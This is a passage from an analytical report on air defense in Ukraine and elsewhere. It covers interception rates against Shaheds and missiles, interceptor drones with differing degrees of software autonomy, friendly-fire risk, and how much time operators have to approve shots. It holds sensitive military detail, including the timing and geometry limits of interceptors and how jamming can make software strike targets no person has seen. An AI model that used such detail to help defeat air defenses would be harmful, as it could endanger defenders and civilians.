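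The change in the mix of drones accounts for much of the drop after November 20. If Ukraine had stopped the same share of each type on December 5 as on November 20, its overall rate would have been 85 percent. The actual rate was 75 percent, so it also did worse against the jets, though about five drones were still flying at the time of the count. On November 7, jets made up 137 of 172 drones and Ukraine stopped 149 of the total, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026). At the November 20 rates, it would have stopped 148.

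Smaller raids without a published split fall in a similar range. UNN's *Russia Attacked Ukraine With Ballistic Missiles, 135 of 162 Drones Neutralized* (2026) reports that 83 percent of drones were neutralized on November 10, and the agency's reports for November 11 and 21 give 88 and 79 percent. A raid's size is so far a poor guide to the share of drones that get through. The largest raid this autumn had the highest neutralization rate, probably because most of its drones were slow or were decoys.

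Results against cruise missiles vary widely from one raid to the next. Ukraine stopped 79 of 84 on November 20 and all 25 on December 5. In between, it stopped only 23 of 36, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026). The routes, the targets and the units along the way are likelier explanations than the missiles' speed, which can't have changed that much in two weeks.

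Ballistic missiles have been the hardest to stop throughout. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the interception rate for them had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. It linked the drop to changes that let Russian missiles steer sharply in their last seconds. The rate on November 20, 2026, 11 percent, was close to that low.

### The F-16 lost in August 2024

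Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so its air defense crews rarely have to worry about hitting an airliner. Mistakes most endanger Ukraine's own fighters, whose pilots hunt the same cruise missiles as the ground batteries.

Lieutenant Colonel Oleksiy Mes died when his F-16 crashed during the raid of August 26, 2024, only three weeks after Ukraine had presented its first F-16s. The military announced the loss on August 29. It said the F-16s had shot down four cruise missiles in the raid and that contact with one jet was lost as it approached its next target.

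Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said that a Patriot battery had shot the jet down because of poor coordination between units. Zelensky dismissed the air force commander the next day but didn't publicly give the crash as the reason. The New York Times reported at the time that investigators were considering friendly fire along with mechanical failure and pilot error. The public evidence doesn't establish that a Patriot hit the jet, and there is even less evidence on whether a person would have approved such a shot.

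A crew could make that mistake because a fighter chasing a cruise missile, like the returning jet in the Aegis example, can look much like a missile on radar. IFF should tell them apart, but Ukraine uses both Soviet-designed and Western equipment, and their IFF systems weren't built to work together. If the pilot hits the missile, the fighter may be the only object left on the missile's course.

The usual protection is to keep fighters and batteries apart, by giving each its own area or by having one hold fire while the other works. This leaves the battery less time to engage. If its crew waits one minute for a fighter to turn away, a cruise missile gets more than 14 kilometers closer, and the 147 seconds in the earlier example shrink to 87, which is still enough for a person to approve a shot. Automatic firing would save a few of those seconds, but it would also make a late message from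 a controller about the fighter more dangerous.

Pilots face other risks. On June 29, 2025, Lieutenant Colonel Maksym Ustymenko died after shooting down seven targets from an F-16. According to the air force, the last engagement damaged his aircraft.

### Which shortage matters for each weapon

Ukraine can't use the best interceptors on every target because there aren't enough of them. It destroyed more than 5,000 Shaheds in May 2026, or about 160 a day, according to a manufacturer's press release, sUAS News' *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026). Firing two Patriot interceptors at each would take 10,000 a month, while Park puts the entire U.S. stock at under 1,000.

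The shortage of interceptors probably also explains more of the failures to stop ballistic missiles than slow approval does. UNN counted seven waves of ballistic missiles against Kyiv on November 20, with about four missiles per wave. If a wave's missiles arrive together, the 15 seconds in the earlier Patriot example work out to less than four seconds per missile. Crews could have removed the approval delay by switching to automatic mode, but this wouldn't have given them more interceptors or helped the interceptors hit a missile that steers at the end of its flight. Ihnat said only that the reasons for the poor result were understood.

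Another answer is to attack the launchers. Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces struck three of them during the same night and destroyed one.

Each battery has little time to engage a cruise missile, but the missile may pass several batteries on its way to the target. A missile over Vinnytsia, in central Ukraine, is still about 23 minutes from Lviv if it flies straight there. After a miss, a fighter or another battery farther along the route can try again, provided it is in the right place. Adding batteries along the route would help more than saving a few seconds at each one.

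Whether a gun team can intercept a drone depends on how far the team can move before the drone arrives. Suppose a team gets a warning when a drone is 60 kilometers away, needs five minutes to set up, and drives at 50 kilometers an hour on straight roads. It has time to drive 12 kilometers to intercept a propeller-driven Shahed, but less than two to intercept the faster jet-powered version. With one kilometer of gun range added on each side, covering a 200-kilometer line takes eight teams against the slower drone and 36 against the faster one. Each team can engage only one drone at a time, and a raid like that of November 20 keeps crews on alert all night.

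The jets also outrun some interceptor drones. The one in the press release flies at 450 kilometers an hour, so it can't catch the faster jet from behind. Williams (2026) reports in *Fast-flying Shahed drones spur new class of interceptors* that one company is looking at rocket- or jet-powered models. Automatic firing might save the gun team a second or two of the 14 seconds in which it can shoot at a fast jet, but the truck would still take just as long to reach the right road.

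## Interceptor drones and how much of the shot they automate

An interceptor drone can fly to a Shahed, while a gun team has to get its truck under the Shahed's path. The cheapest interceptor models cost about $1,000. Ukraine began using interceptor drones widely in August 2025. UNN cites General Oleksandr Syrskyi as saying that they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026.

Interceptor drones are slower than interceptor missiles, so the crew has to launch them earlier but then has much longer to keep checking the target and call off the attack. A drone flying at 250 kilometers an hour takes almost five minutes to travel 20 kilometers, which a missile can cover in about 20 seconds.

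### From radar track to impact

The P1-SUN, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, takes off straight up and then tips forward 90 degrees so that its bullet-shaped nose leads. DroneXL (2026) gives its speed as about 350 kilometers an hour, nearly twice that of a propeller-driven Shahed. The interceptor has a small explosive charge in its tip, but pilots say ramming the Shahed is often enough to bring it down.

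A pilot and a navigator fly the interceptor together. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026) describe the crew's work, based on a course they took as U.S. soldiers. After radar or another sensor detects the Shahed, the navigator plans the route on a tablet, talks the pilot toward the target, and keeps an antenna pointed at the interceptor to maintain the radio link. The pilot steers by video from the interceptor, using a thermal camera at night.

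Some models have terminal guidance, meaning software takes over for the last stretch of the flight. The software finds the Shahed in the camera image and typically steers so that the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, which puts the two on a collision course. A newer version, the P1-SUN Long, can detect a target up to 800 meters away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). The table shows how long it takes to close those 800 meters if the interceptor flies at 350 kilometers an hour.

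| Approach | Closing speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| From behind a propeller-driven Shahed (185 km/h) | 165 km/h | 17 seconds |
| Head-on toward a propeller-driven Shahed | 535 km/h | 5 seconds |
| Head-on toward a jet-powered Shahed (500 km/h) | 850 km/h | 3 seconds |

A pilot can hardly spot a target, line up and hit it in three seconds, but software can correct the course many times a second. The crew can decide to attack before launch or during the flight, so that decision doesn't have to fit into those three seconds.

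### Who does each task

*AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) reposts Maria Varenikova's New York Times report on a test of the P1-SUN Long interceptor drone. Its software, which SkyFall trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, marked a replica Shahed with a green square long before the pilot could have spotted it. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear on his screen, set the software to follow the target and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to strike.

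The table compares the interceptor in that test with two other Ukrainian ones. Pilots fly the original Sting, made by Wild Hornets, entirely by hand. The interceptor from MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up, is the most automated.

| Task | Sting | P1-SUN Long | MaXon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Crew | Crew | Operator, on a screen |
| Order the launch | Crew | Crew | Operator, with a button |
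| Fly to the target | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Spot it on camera | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Confirm what it is | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Steer the last stretch | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Give a final order to strike | Pilot | Pilot | Nobody, but the operator can cancel |

Merops, a U.S. system backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, falls between the P1-SUN Long and MaXon in how much of the shot it automates. Its interceptor can fly by itself or under an operator's control (Army Recognition), and it steers itself as it nears the target, using radio signals, radar or heat (Army Times, 2026). It can explode near the target, so it doesn't need a direct hit. The United States sent more than 20 Merops systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran (Rozouvan, *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations*).

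Software also helps guns shoot at drones. Varenikova mentions ground robots with machine guns that use AI to identify small quadcopters quickly, but doesn't say who decides when they fire. Against larger drones, an automatic turret would help mainly by aiming more accurately. A heavy machine gun's bullet takes roughly 1.5 seconds to travel one kilometer. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed moves about 75 meters and a fast jet-powered one about 200, so a gunner has to aim that far ahead of it.

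Faster drones can cut a gun team's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. That leaves very little time to find the drone, aim and correct. But someone who has followed the drone on a tablet for several minutes could already have approved it as a target for a turret that aims and fires by itself.

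### What the 95 percent counts

In June 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Next-generation interceptors*, announced a MaXon system that automates 95 percent of an interception, from launching the drone to destroying the Shahed. DroneXL reports that a special-purpose unit in the Kharkiv region made the first confirmed combat interceptions with it on June 8. In February, MaXon was still testing the guidance for the last stretch of the flight, according to Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026).

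The operator presses one button to launch MaXon's interceptor, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. It can stay in the air for up to 70 minutes. When a Shahed appears on the radar display, the operator selects it and presses "Start". The interceptor flies toward it on autopilot, and software from a Dutch company that MaXon won't name recognizes the target and steers the interceptor into it. The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

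The ministry doesn't explain how it arrived at 95 percent. DroneXL describes the Kharkiv interceptions as 90 to 95 percent autonomous, with pilots making only minor corrections, so the figure probably describes how much of the work software did. It isn't a hit rate or the share of decisions made by software. For example, if the interceptor flies for almost five minutes and the operator spends 14 seconds selecting the target and pressing the button, software does 95 percent of the work, measured by time, but a person still makes the decision to fire.

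Here the operator approves the shot and then has several minutes to change their mind. According to a later DroneXL article, the operator also gives a final order to strike, but the ministry describes only one command to engage, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, described the operator's part as "one click" in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).

### Steering to a target and choosing one

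Software that steers an interceptor to a Shahed the operator picked replaces the pilot's flying skill, but if it also picks the Shahed, it replaces the operator's judgment about what to attack. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction for homing missiles.

Software that steers an interceptor can also end up choosing its target. MaXon's operator selects a track on a radar display, and minutes later the interceptor's camera has to find the object that belongs to it. Picking the wrong object hardly matters if it is another Shahed flying close by, but it matters a great deal if it is a Ukrainian helicopter chasing the Shahed. Bower and Martire say identifying friendly forces is difficult, especially when several crews defend overlapping areas. The P1-SUN Long reduces this risk by having the pilot look at the object before the software takes over.

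Jamming can remove that check. TECH WARS, a newsletter by the defense technology writer Marc Lange, explains that some interceptors lock on once their software calculates a high enough probability that it has found a target. Normally the pilot then triggers the attack, but if the interceptor loses its radio link, the software starts the attack by itself. The pilot may have seen the target if the interceptor locked on before the link failed, but nobody will have seen it if the interceptor locked on afterward. Programming the interceptor to break off when it loses the link would protect friendly aircraft better, but then a Shahed with a jammer could drive it away.

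A slow interceptor also lets people delay part of the decision until after launch. The U.S. Army's *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* describes an interceptor whose operator can abort the attack or redirect it to another target if the first turns out to be friendly. Commanders can therefore launch early and continue working to identify the target during the flight. This reduces the pressure on the launch decision, as long as the link to the interceptor works and someone keeps watching.

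Varenikova reports that SkyFall is testing a system that would launch interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. The company eventually wants all its drones to detect, identify and engage targets on their own, according to Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long*. Software would then choose the target, but an operator with several minutes to recall the interceptor would have a much more useful veto than a sailor watching Phalanx.

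Varenikova writes that human confirmation is now clearly an ethical limitation rather than a technological one. But she also says that telling friendly forces from enemies remains a major challenge, which is a technical reason to keep a person involved.

### Pilots, radio links and faster targets

Ukraine has more trouble finding pilots than building interceptors. SkyFall says it can make 50,000 a month, but each pilot can fly only one at a time, and skilled pilots are on duty around the clock. Bower and Martire took the P1-SUN course's entry test with 30 to 40 students who had just finished a three-week course on another drone. Nearly half the class failed. The rest trained for four days and then had to pass a written exam and a test flight, which some also failed.

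Merops needs less training. Army Recognition says operators can learn it within a few days, while Defence Blog's *Eric Schmidt's drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany* puts training for the four-person crew at about two weeks.

Radio links are another limit. Bower and Martire write that only six to eight interceptors can fly in one area before their video signals seriously interfere with each other. Russia has also started attaching jammers to Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press. An interceptor that flies and homes in by itself doesn't need a constant video link, though the operator still needs some connection to cancel the attack.

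Software helps less with darkness and bad weather, because it often relies on the same camera as the pilot. DroneXL reports that Russia has added rear-facing infrared spotlights to Shaheds to blind thermal cameras, which would affect both the pilot and the software. MaXon has been working on adding a radar for poor visibility.

Jet-powered Shaheds create a timing problem. MaXon's interceptor normally chases at no more than 250 kilometers an hour, so it can't catch a jet flying at 500 from behind. It has to start ahead of the jet and close enough to its path. With $v_i$ for the interceptor's speed and $v_t$ for the jet's, it can reach the jet only if

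$$\sin\theta \leq \frac{v_i}{v_t}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle, measured at the jet, between its course and the direction to the interceptor. At these speeds the limit is 30 degrees. If the interceptor starts 20 kilometers ahead of the jet, it can be up to 11.5 kilometers to either side of the jet's path. A minute later the jet is 8.3 kilometers closer, and the limit has shrunk to 6.7 kilometers.

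Slow detection or a late launch can therefore prevent the intercept. But taking ten seconds to approve the shot reduces the 11.5 kilometers by only 0.8. The shortage of pilots, the jamming and the jets' speed are good reasons to automate the flying, but none requires software to choose the target. The pressure to automate that choice comes mainly from large raids, in which one operator might have to approve many targets in quick succession.

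### Kills, hit rates and doubts

Interceptors shoot down many drones. Syrskyi's count of 3,500 for May equals about 42 percent of the 8,300 drones and missiles that Russia launched in large attacks that month, a total given by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats* (2026). The real share could be well below 42 percent, because his count may include reconnaissance drones. Fedorov said in the spring that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled in four months. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, also credits new drone defenses in particular for Ukraine's improving results.

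These figures don't show how often an interceptor hits, because they leave out the ones that missed. Hit rates come mostly from people with a commercial interest in the interceptors. In June 2026, a co-founder of the British company Cambridge Aerospace said its Skyhammer interceptor was 70 percent effective, according to *Cambridge Aerospace says Skyhammer turbojet interceptor UAV 70% effective* (Rozouvan, 2026). He said the figure covered all of the company's activity, which could include tests as well as combat.

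Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* reports that Merops has hit rates of up to 95 percent against Shahed-type drones. According to DroneXL, that figure counts only interceptors that the pilot has already guided to within sight of the target. If 60 percent of interceptors got that far, for example, and 95 percent of those hit, the hit rate for all interceptors launched would be 57 percent.

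In an October 2026 post on TECH WARS, Lange wrote that interceptors shoot down few or no target drones in most demonstrations. He blames cheap sensors and AI that is hard to train and easily fooled. Lange says he tests such systems for weaknesses, but he doesn't name the demonstrations or give numbers. A Ukrainian crew member quoted in Lucorg's *How Ukraine's air defence warriors take aim at Putin's drone swarms* calls most advertised interceptors "mostly hype" but praises the ones his own unit uses.

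The doubts about autonomy are consistent with the high kill counts, because people piloted the drones in most of the successful interceptions. SkyFall claims that its P1-SUN drones shot down more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months, SOFX reports. According to Varenikova, AI has assisted in only dozens of the company's interceptions since November 2025. Lange cites Ukraine's thousands of interceptor pilots as evidence that autonomy is hard.

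Bower and Martire wrote in April 2026 that intercepting drones at the push of a button was "currently economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needed excellent radars, expensive cameras and temperamental AI. MaXon succeeded two months later with interceptors that cost about $3,500 each, so they were too pessimistic about whether it could work at all. But a few kills in one region don't show that it works reliably, and that price excludes the radar network.

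Interceptor drones can be good value even with a mediocre hit rate. If only one P1-SUN in five hit, each kill would cost about $5,000 in interceptors, compared with an estimated $40,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed. The minutes lost on each miss would matter more than the money.

### Missile-like interceptors for the jets

*Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the newest jet-powered Shahed, the Geran-4, uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors. SkyFall has responded with JetKiller, a faster version of its P1-SUN interceptor. A spokesperson told Janes in July that the jets can't hold their top speed for long without running out of fuel, and that the interceptor strikes when they slow down.

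Other companies are building interceptors with jet engines. One of these interceptors, the Griffen, was flying with two Ukrainian Air Force units by September, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds*. In October, KP.UA reported, Fedorov said that another new interceptor in combat trials had shot down two jet-powered drones heading for Kyiv. Jet-powered drones still got through at a much higher rate than slower drones in that autumn's raids.

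On October 26, the German company Helsing presented two interceptors that are closer to missiles. The AD-1 Inferno has a jet engine and can circle while waiting for a target. The AD-2 Ambush reaches about 3,000 kilometers an hour and has a range of more than 20 kilometers, according to company figures in Vesti, a Russian state outlet. In *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones*, Sprenger (2026) puts the price at under $100,000 a shot.

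Helsing is relying on a radar seeker that it can mass-produce, according to hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026). The seeker sends out its own pulses and follows the echo, so it can work in darkness and cloud without a pilot watching a video feed.

A faster interceptor gives a crew more time to decide before launch but less time to stop it afterward. Suppose a crew wants to hit an approaching jet 20 kilometers from the launcher. The AD-2 missile needs about 24 seconds to get there, so the crew can wait until the jet is about 23 kilometers away, but then has only those 24 seconds to stop the missile. A P1-SUN flying at 350 kilometers an hour needs almost three and a half minutes, so the crew has to launch it three minutes earlier, when the jet is still 49 kilometers away.

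Safronov (2026) reports in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* that Helsing's control software, Contra, manages the interceptors independently. Helsing says Contra can handle thousands of drones and missiles at once. "Independently" could still mean that a person approves the targets and Contra assigns and steers the interceptors. The AD-2 leaves more time for approval before launch than slower interceptor drones do, so a military that also let Contra choose the targets would more likely do so because of the number of targets than because of their speed.

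## What a crew can judge in seconds, and how many targets it can handle

The number of targets one operator can handle depends on how long each decision takes. The Iron Dome officers and the crew of the *Carney* took between three and 20 seconds. They were all already watching for the kind of weapon that came, so a crew caught by surprise would probably take longer.

### What fits into one decision

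Naval air defense officers classify an object by comparing it with mental templates built from 22 factors, according to research summarized in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*. The nine most important are the object's signal emissions, course, speed, altitude, point of origin, IFF response, flight profile and distance, plus any intelligence about it. An operator who spent one second on each of these would need nine seconds. Three seconds is enough time to notice and accept the computer's proposal, but hardly enough to check it.

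*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reserves the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving. Accepting whatever the system recommends, which psychologists call automation bias, wouldn't count.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people follow wrong advice. In May 2025, they showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries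 who were 25 or younger, had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

The cadets seem to have weighed the advice instead of simply obeying it. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, they switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they were told in the instructions that the adviser had been extensively tested.

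Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and only a change of answer counted as following the advice. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

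The cadets' 8 percent is low, but at that rate operators would still let through two of every 25 mistaken proposals. Operators also get less information from a radar track than from a picture of an aircraft, and the cadets faced no danger if they hesitated.

### Approval and veto when time runs out

Approval and veto lead to the same result if the operator judges every track in time. The difference appears when some tracks go unexamined.

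Suppose a computer proposes shooting at 100 tracks, of which 95 are hostile and five are friendly. The operator has time to examine 80 and judges all of those correctly. If the other 20 have the same mix, they include 19 hostile tracks and one friendly one. A system that needs the operator's approval to fire would shoot at none of these 20, sparing the friendly aircraft but letting 19 weapons through, while a system that fires unless the operator vetoes it would shoot at all 20, including the friendly aircraft.

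Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, compared such arrangements in a small experiment for the U.S. Army. Untrained participants had to identify approaching aircraft on a simulated air defense display. There were five clues to each aircraft's identity. The computer used four of them, and participants had to learn the fifth for themselves. They worked in four conditions:

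- The participant identified every aircraft.
- The computer picked out the aircraft whose clues conflicted most and directed the participant to those.
- The computer identified every aircraft, and the participant could overrule it.
- The computer identified every aircraft alone.

With few aircraft to identify, all three arrangements that involved a person did better than the computer alone. With many, people added their full benefit only when the computer chose which aircraft they looked at. Being able to overrule the computer helped less when participants had to find its mistakes themselves. The researchers called their results preliminary, and the participants weren't soldiers, but the experiment tests the choice between approval and veto more directly than most.

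Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found a similar problem in simulated air strikes. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four armed drones in two half-hour sessions. In one version of the software, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator, who had up to 30 seconds' notice, vetoed the action. In the other three, the operator ordered each shot and had varying amounts of help with planning.

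Commanders sometimes canceled a target by text message. Participants hit one canceled target in the sessions with few changes of plan and seven in the busier ones. The busier sessions also had more cancellations, normally three instead of two, but that accounts for only a small part of the increase.

People with a veto answered questions about the current situation most accurately, apparently because they had more time to watch the screens. Yet they hit more canceled targets than people in two of the three groups that ordered their own shots. Each group had only three people, so the difference could be chance, but it fits one way a veto can fail. The message about the target arrived in one window, the notice of the coming shot appeared in another, and the drone fired unless the operator connected the two. An Aegis crew that hears a damaged fighter's pilot on the radio has to make the same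 kind of connection.

### Staying alert through a long watch

Participants in an experiment know that something will happen within minutes, whereas an air defense crew may wait for weeks. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

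Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay vigilant. People lose attention when nothing unusual happens, so they are slower to notice when something goes wrong. They then need more time to work out what is happening because they haven't been following events closely.

Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than people, and then rely on a person to recognize when the machine is wrong. Hawley and colleagues call this a Catch-22. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), which reports an experiment on tracking vessels from a submarine, says broader research has found that more automation tends to improve performance and reduce workload, but that operators understand the situation less well and do worse when they have to take over.

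Hawley expects the same trouble with self-driving cars, whose drivers may have to stop whatever they are doing and take the wheel. But the time a driver needs is a poor guide to the time a missile crew needs, because the tasks differ. A driver can see the road and has to steer, while an air defense operator must work out what a symbol on a display represents and may then only have to press a button.

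False alarms also wear down a crew's attention. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer commander said that radar clutter in the Red Sea regularly appears as a long line, as if something were approaching the ship at 780 knots, and then vanishes. He worried that sailors delete clutter so routinely "that you could end up dropping a missile".

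A real object at 780 knots would cover the 28 kilometers from the radar horizon in the sea-skimming example in about 70 seconds. A sailor who waits to see whether the line disappears uses up time the crew needs to decide. If ten such lines appear in each watch and the sailor stands two watches a day, he or she will see 1,200 false alarms in 60 days.

### When targets arrive together

Suppose six missiles arrive at once, the crew has 40 seconds to decide, and one operator needs 8 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only five shots in that time, so the sixth missile gets through.

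Researchers who study how many drones one person can control use the same arithmetic. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) gives the formula as

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

where $FO$, the fan-out, is the number of vehicles, $IT$ is the time the operator has to spend on one of them, and $NT$ is how long the operator can then ignore it. With 8 seconds of attention and 32 seconds of neglect, the answer is five. The formula assumes that all the vehicles are alike and that the operator loses no time between them. If moving from one track to the next takes 2 seconds, the operator in the missile example clears only four.

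The table applies this arithmetic to windows from the earlier examples. Three seconds is about the shortest time that an Iron Dome officer described, and 20 seconds is the longest that the *Carney*'s commander gave. The calculation is for targets that all arrive together, with one operator approving each separately.

| Threat | Window | Targets at 3 s each | At 8 s each | At 20 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
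| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 13 s | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Short-range ballistic missile, Patriot without a cue | 15 s | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rocket fired from 10 km away | 24 s | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 70 s | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Short-range ballistic missile, Patriot with a cue | 72 s | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| Land-attack cruise missile | 147 s | 49 | 18 | 7 |
| Propeller-driven Shahed, detected at 25 km | About 6 min | 120 | 45 | 18 |

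These are upper limits, since nobody can make 120 sound decisions in six minutes without a pause. They also show that the number of targets an operator can handle depends heavily on what counts as approval. One operator has time to approve engaging four supersonic missiles by pressing a button every three seconds, but not to examine even one of them for 20 seconds.

If a raid is instead spread over a night, with 500 drones arriving over six hours, one arrives every 43 seconds on average. Approving each engagement in 8 seconds would take a total of 67 minutes. Spending 40 seconds on each, which allows a careful check, would take more than five and a half hours and leave a single operator almost no slack.

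Drones don't arrive at even intervals, so a queue forms long before the checks add up to six hours of work. With random arrivals and 40-second checks, each drone would wait about four minutes on average for the operator. A second operator would cut the average wait to about six seconds. There is enough time for a person to approve every shot in this raid, provided the defense assigns enough operators. In practice, the drones would also be spread among many batteries, so each crew would have fewer to check unless a large group flew toward its battery.

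Operators who fall behind have to decide what to neglect. Cummings and Mitchell describe one overloaded participant who concentrated on two of four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. An air defense crew can't ignore half of a missile raid without accepting hits, but it can decide beforehand which places matter least, as Israel's military does with Iron Dome.

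### Handling more targets, and what it costs

Adding operators is the simplest remedy. Two can approve ten targets in the 40 seconds if they divide the targets between them. But keeping one seat filled around the clock takes four people, each working 42 hours a week, and more crews need more coordination. In a naval strike group, ships share their tracks over a data link. The former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that the group can force an identity onto a track even if somebody disagrees, so one crew's mistake can spread to the other ships.

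An operator can also approve a whole group at once, for example all the fast, low tracks coming from one direction. That leaves the full 40 seconds to look at the group, but the approval also covers any friendly aircraft in it. If each of 20 tracks has an independent 1 percent chance of being friendly, the group has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one friendly aircraft. Group approval resembles an Aegis doctrine statement, except that the operator writes it in seconds and nobody has tested it.

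The experiment by Chinnis and colleagues had the best results when the computer decided which tracks needed attention. Patton, Wickens and colleagues tested a related aid in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. Participants had to find which of six simulated ships was acting hostile, and software highlighted the most likely one. They often took the software's advice, which made them faster and more accurate even though it was sometimes wrong.

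The weakness of this method is that people stop looking at tracks the computer classifies as unambiguous. In the 1985 experiment, the computer referred tracks to the operator when its clues conflicted. The damaged fighter in the Aegis example might produce no conflict, because every clue would suggest a missile. The operator would then never see the case in which a person could help most.

Commanders can also set the system to fire automatically at one class of target. Suppose six ballistic missiles and four cruise missiles arrive together, each with a 40-second window. Approving all ten would take 80 seconds. If the system fires at the ballistic missiles by itself, the operator needs only 32 seconds for the rest. This works well if the computer classifies targets correctly, but if it mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the system can fire on it without human approval. After 2003,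 the Army gave Patriot crews a way to restore that approval. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track.

Another possibility is an AI adviser that explains its suggestions in words. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested one on ten employees of a simulation company, none with military experience. The participants defended a simulated site against intruders and other threats, either five in sequence or 14 that could overlap. The assistant used OpenAI's language models and gave credible advice, but it didn't improve outcomes or response times. Participants found it distracting, especially when they were busy.

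The assistant could take about ten seconds to produce a recommendation, longer than the whole approval takes in the example. Newer models may answer faster and give better advice. Operators would still need time to read the advice, and they have the least time in a large raid.

### Hawley's dilemma and Gainey's answer

Hawley accepts that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles requires what he calls near-autonomous operation, in which people set goals, supervise loosely and step in only at critical points. But he thinks people are very poor at supervising. He describes current systems as being in a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation isn't reliable enough to run unsupervised and the people watching it can't be counted on to catch its errors.

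Hawley recommends using automation cautiously. He says crews should learn from experience when to trust it, and practice on hard cases. This may reduce mistakes, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because if a crew has only 15 seconds for ten missiles, even an expert can do little more than watch.

The dilemma is less severe for slow drones. A crew with six minutes can examine a suspicious track properly, and a commander who expects hundreds of drones can bring in more operators. An automatic mode may be cheaper than extra crews, but then the reason to use it is cost or a shortage of people, not the drones' speed.

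In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the U.S. Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said future defenses must be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. "We will push ..." he said. He expected swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defenses.

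Gainey's quoted words are narrower than the headline. He wanted the system to identify the threat correctly and then "auto-select the right interceptor", which could still leave a person to approve the shot. The statement about leaving humans out is Defense One's paraphrase. According to the same article, Gainey considered it more important to put more sensors, intelligence and people into the mission. This fits a long drone raid, in which earlier detection and extra operators give crews more time for each decision.

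### Months on watch with a changing crew

The Red Sea campaign tested crews' endurance. Ziezulewicz reports that sailors on watch in a warship's combat information center typically listen to one radio or intercom circuit in each ear. An active-duty officer said ships operate in this "high-stress scenario" from the time they enter the region until they leave.

Drones make the work harder because they are difficult to tell apart from aircraft. The officer said a missile coming out of Yemen at high speed is easy to recognize, but drones "just act like airplanes". When a drone and a friendly jet are close together, the radar or its operators can also swap their identities, so sailors have to check again. The former destroyer commander called this hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

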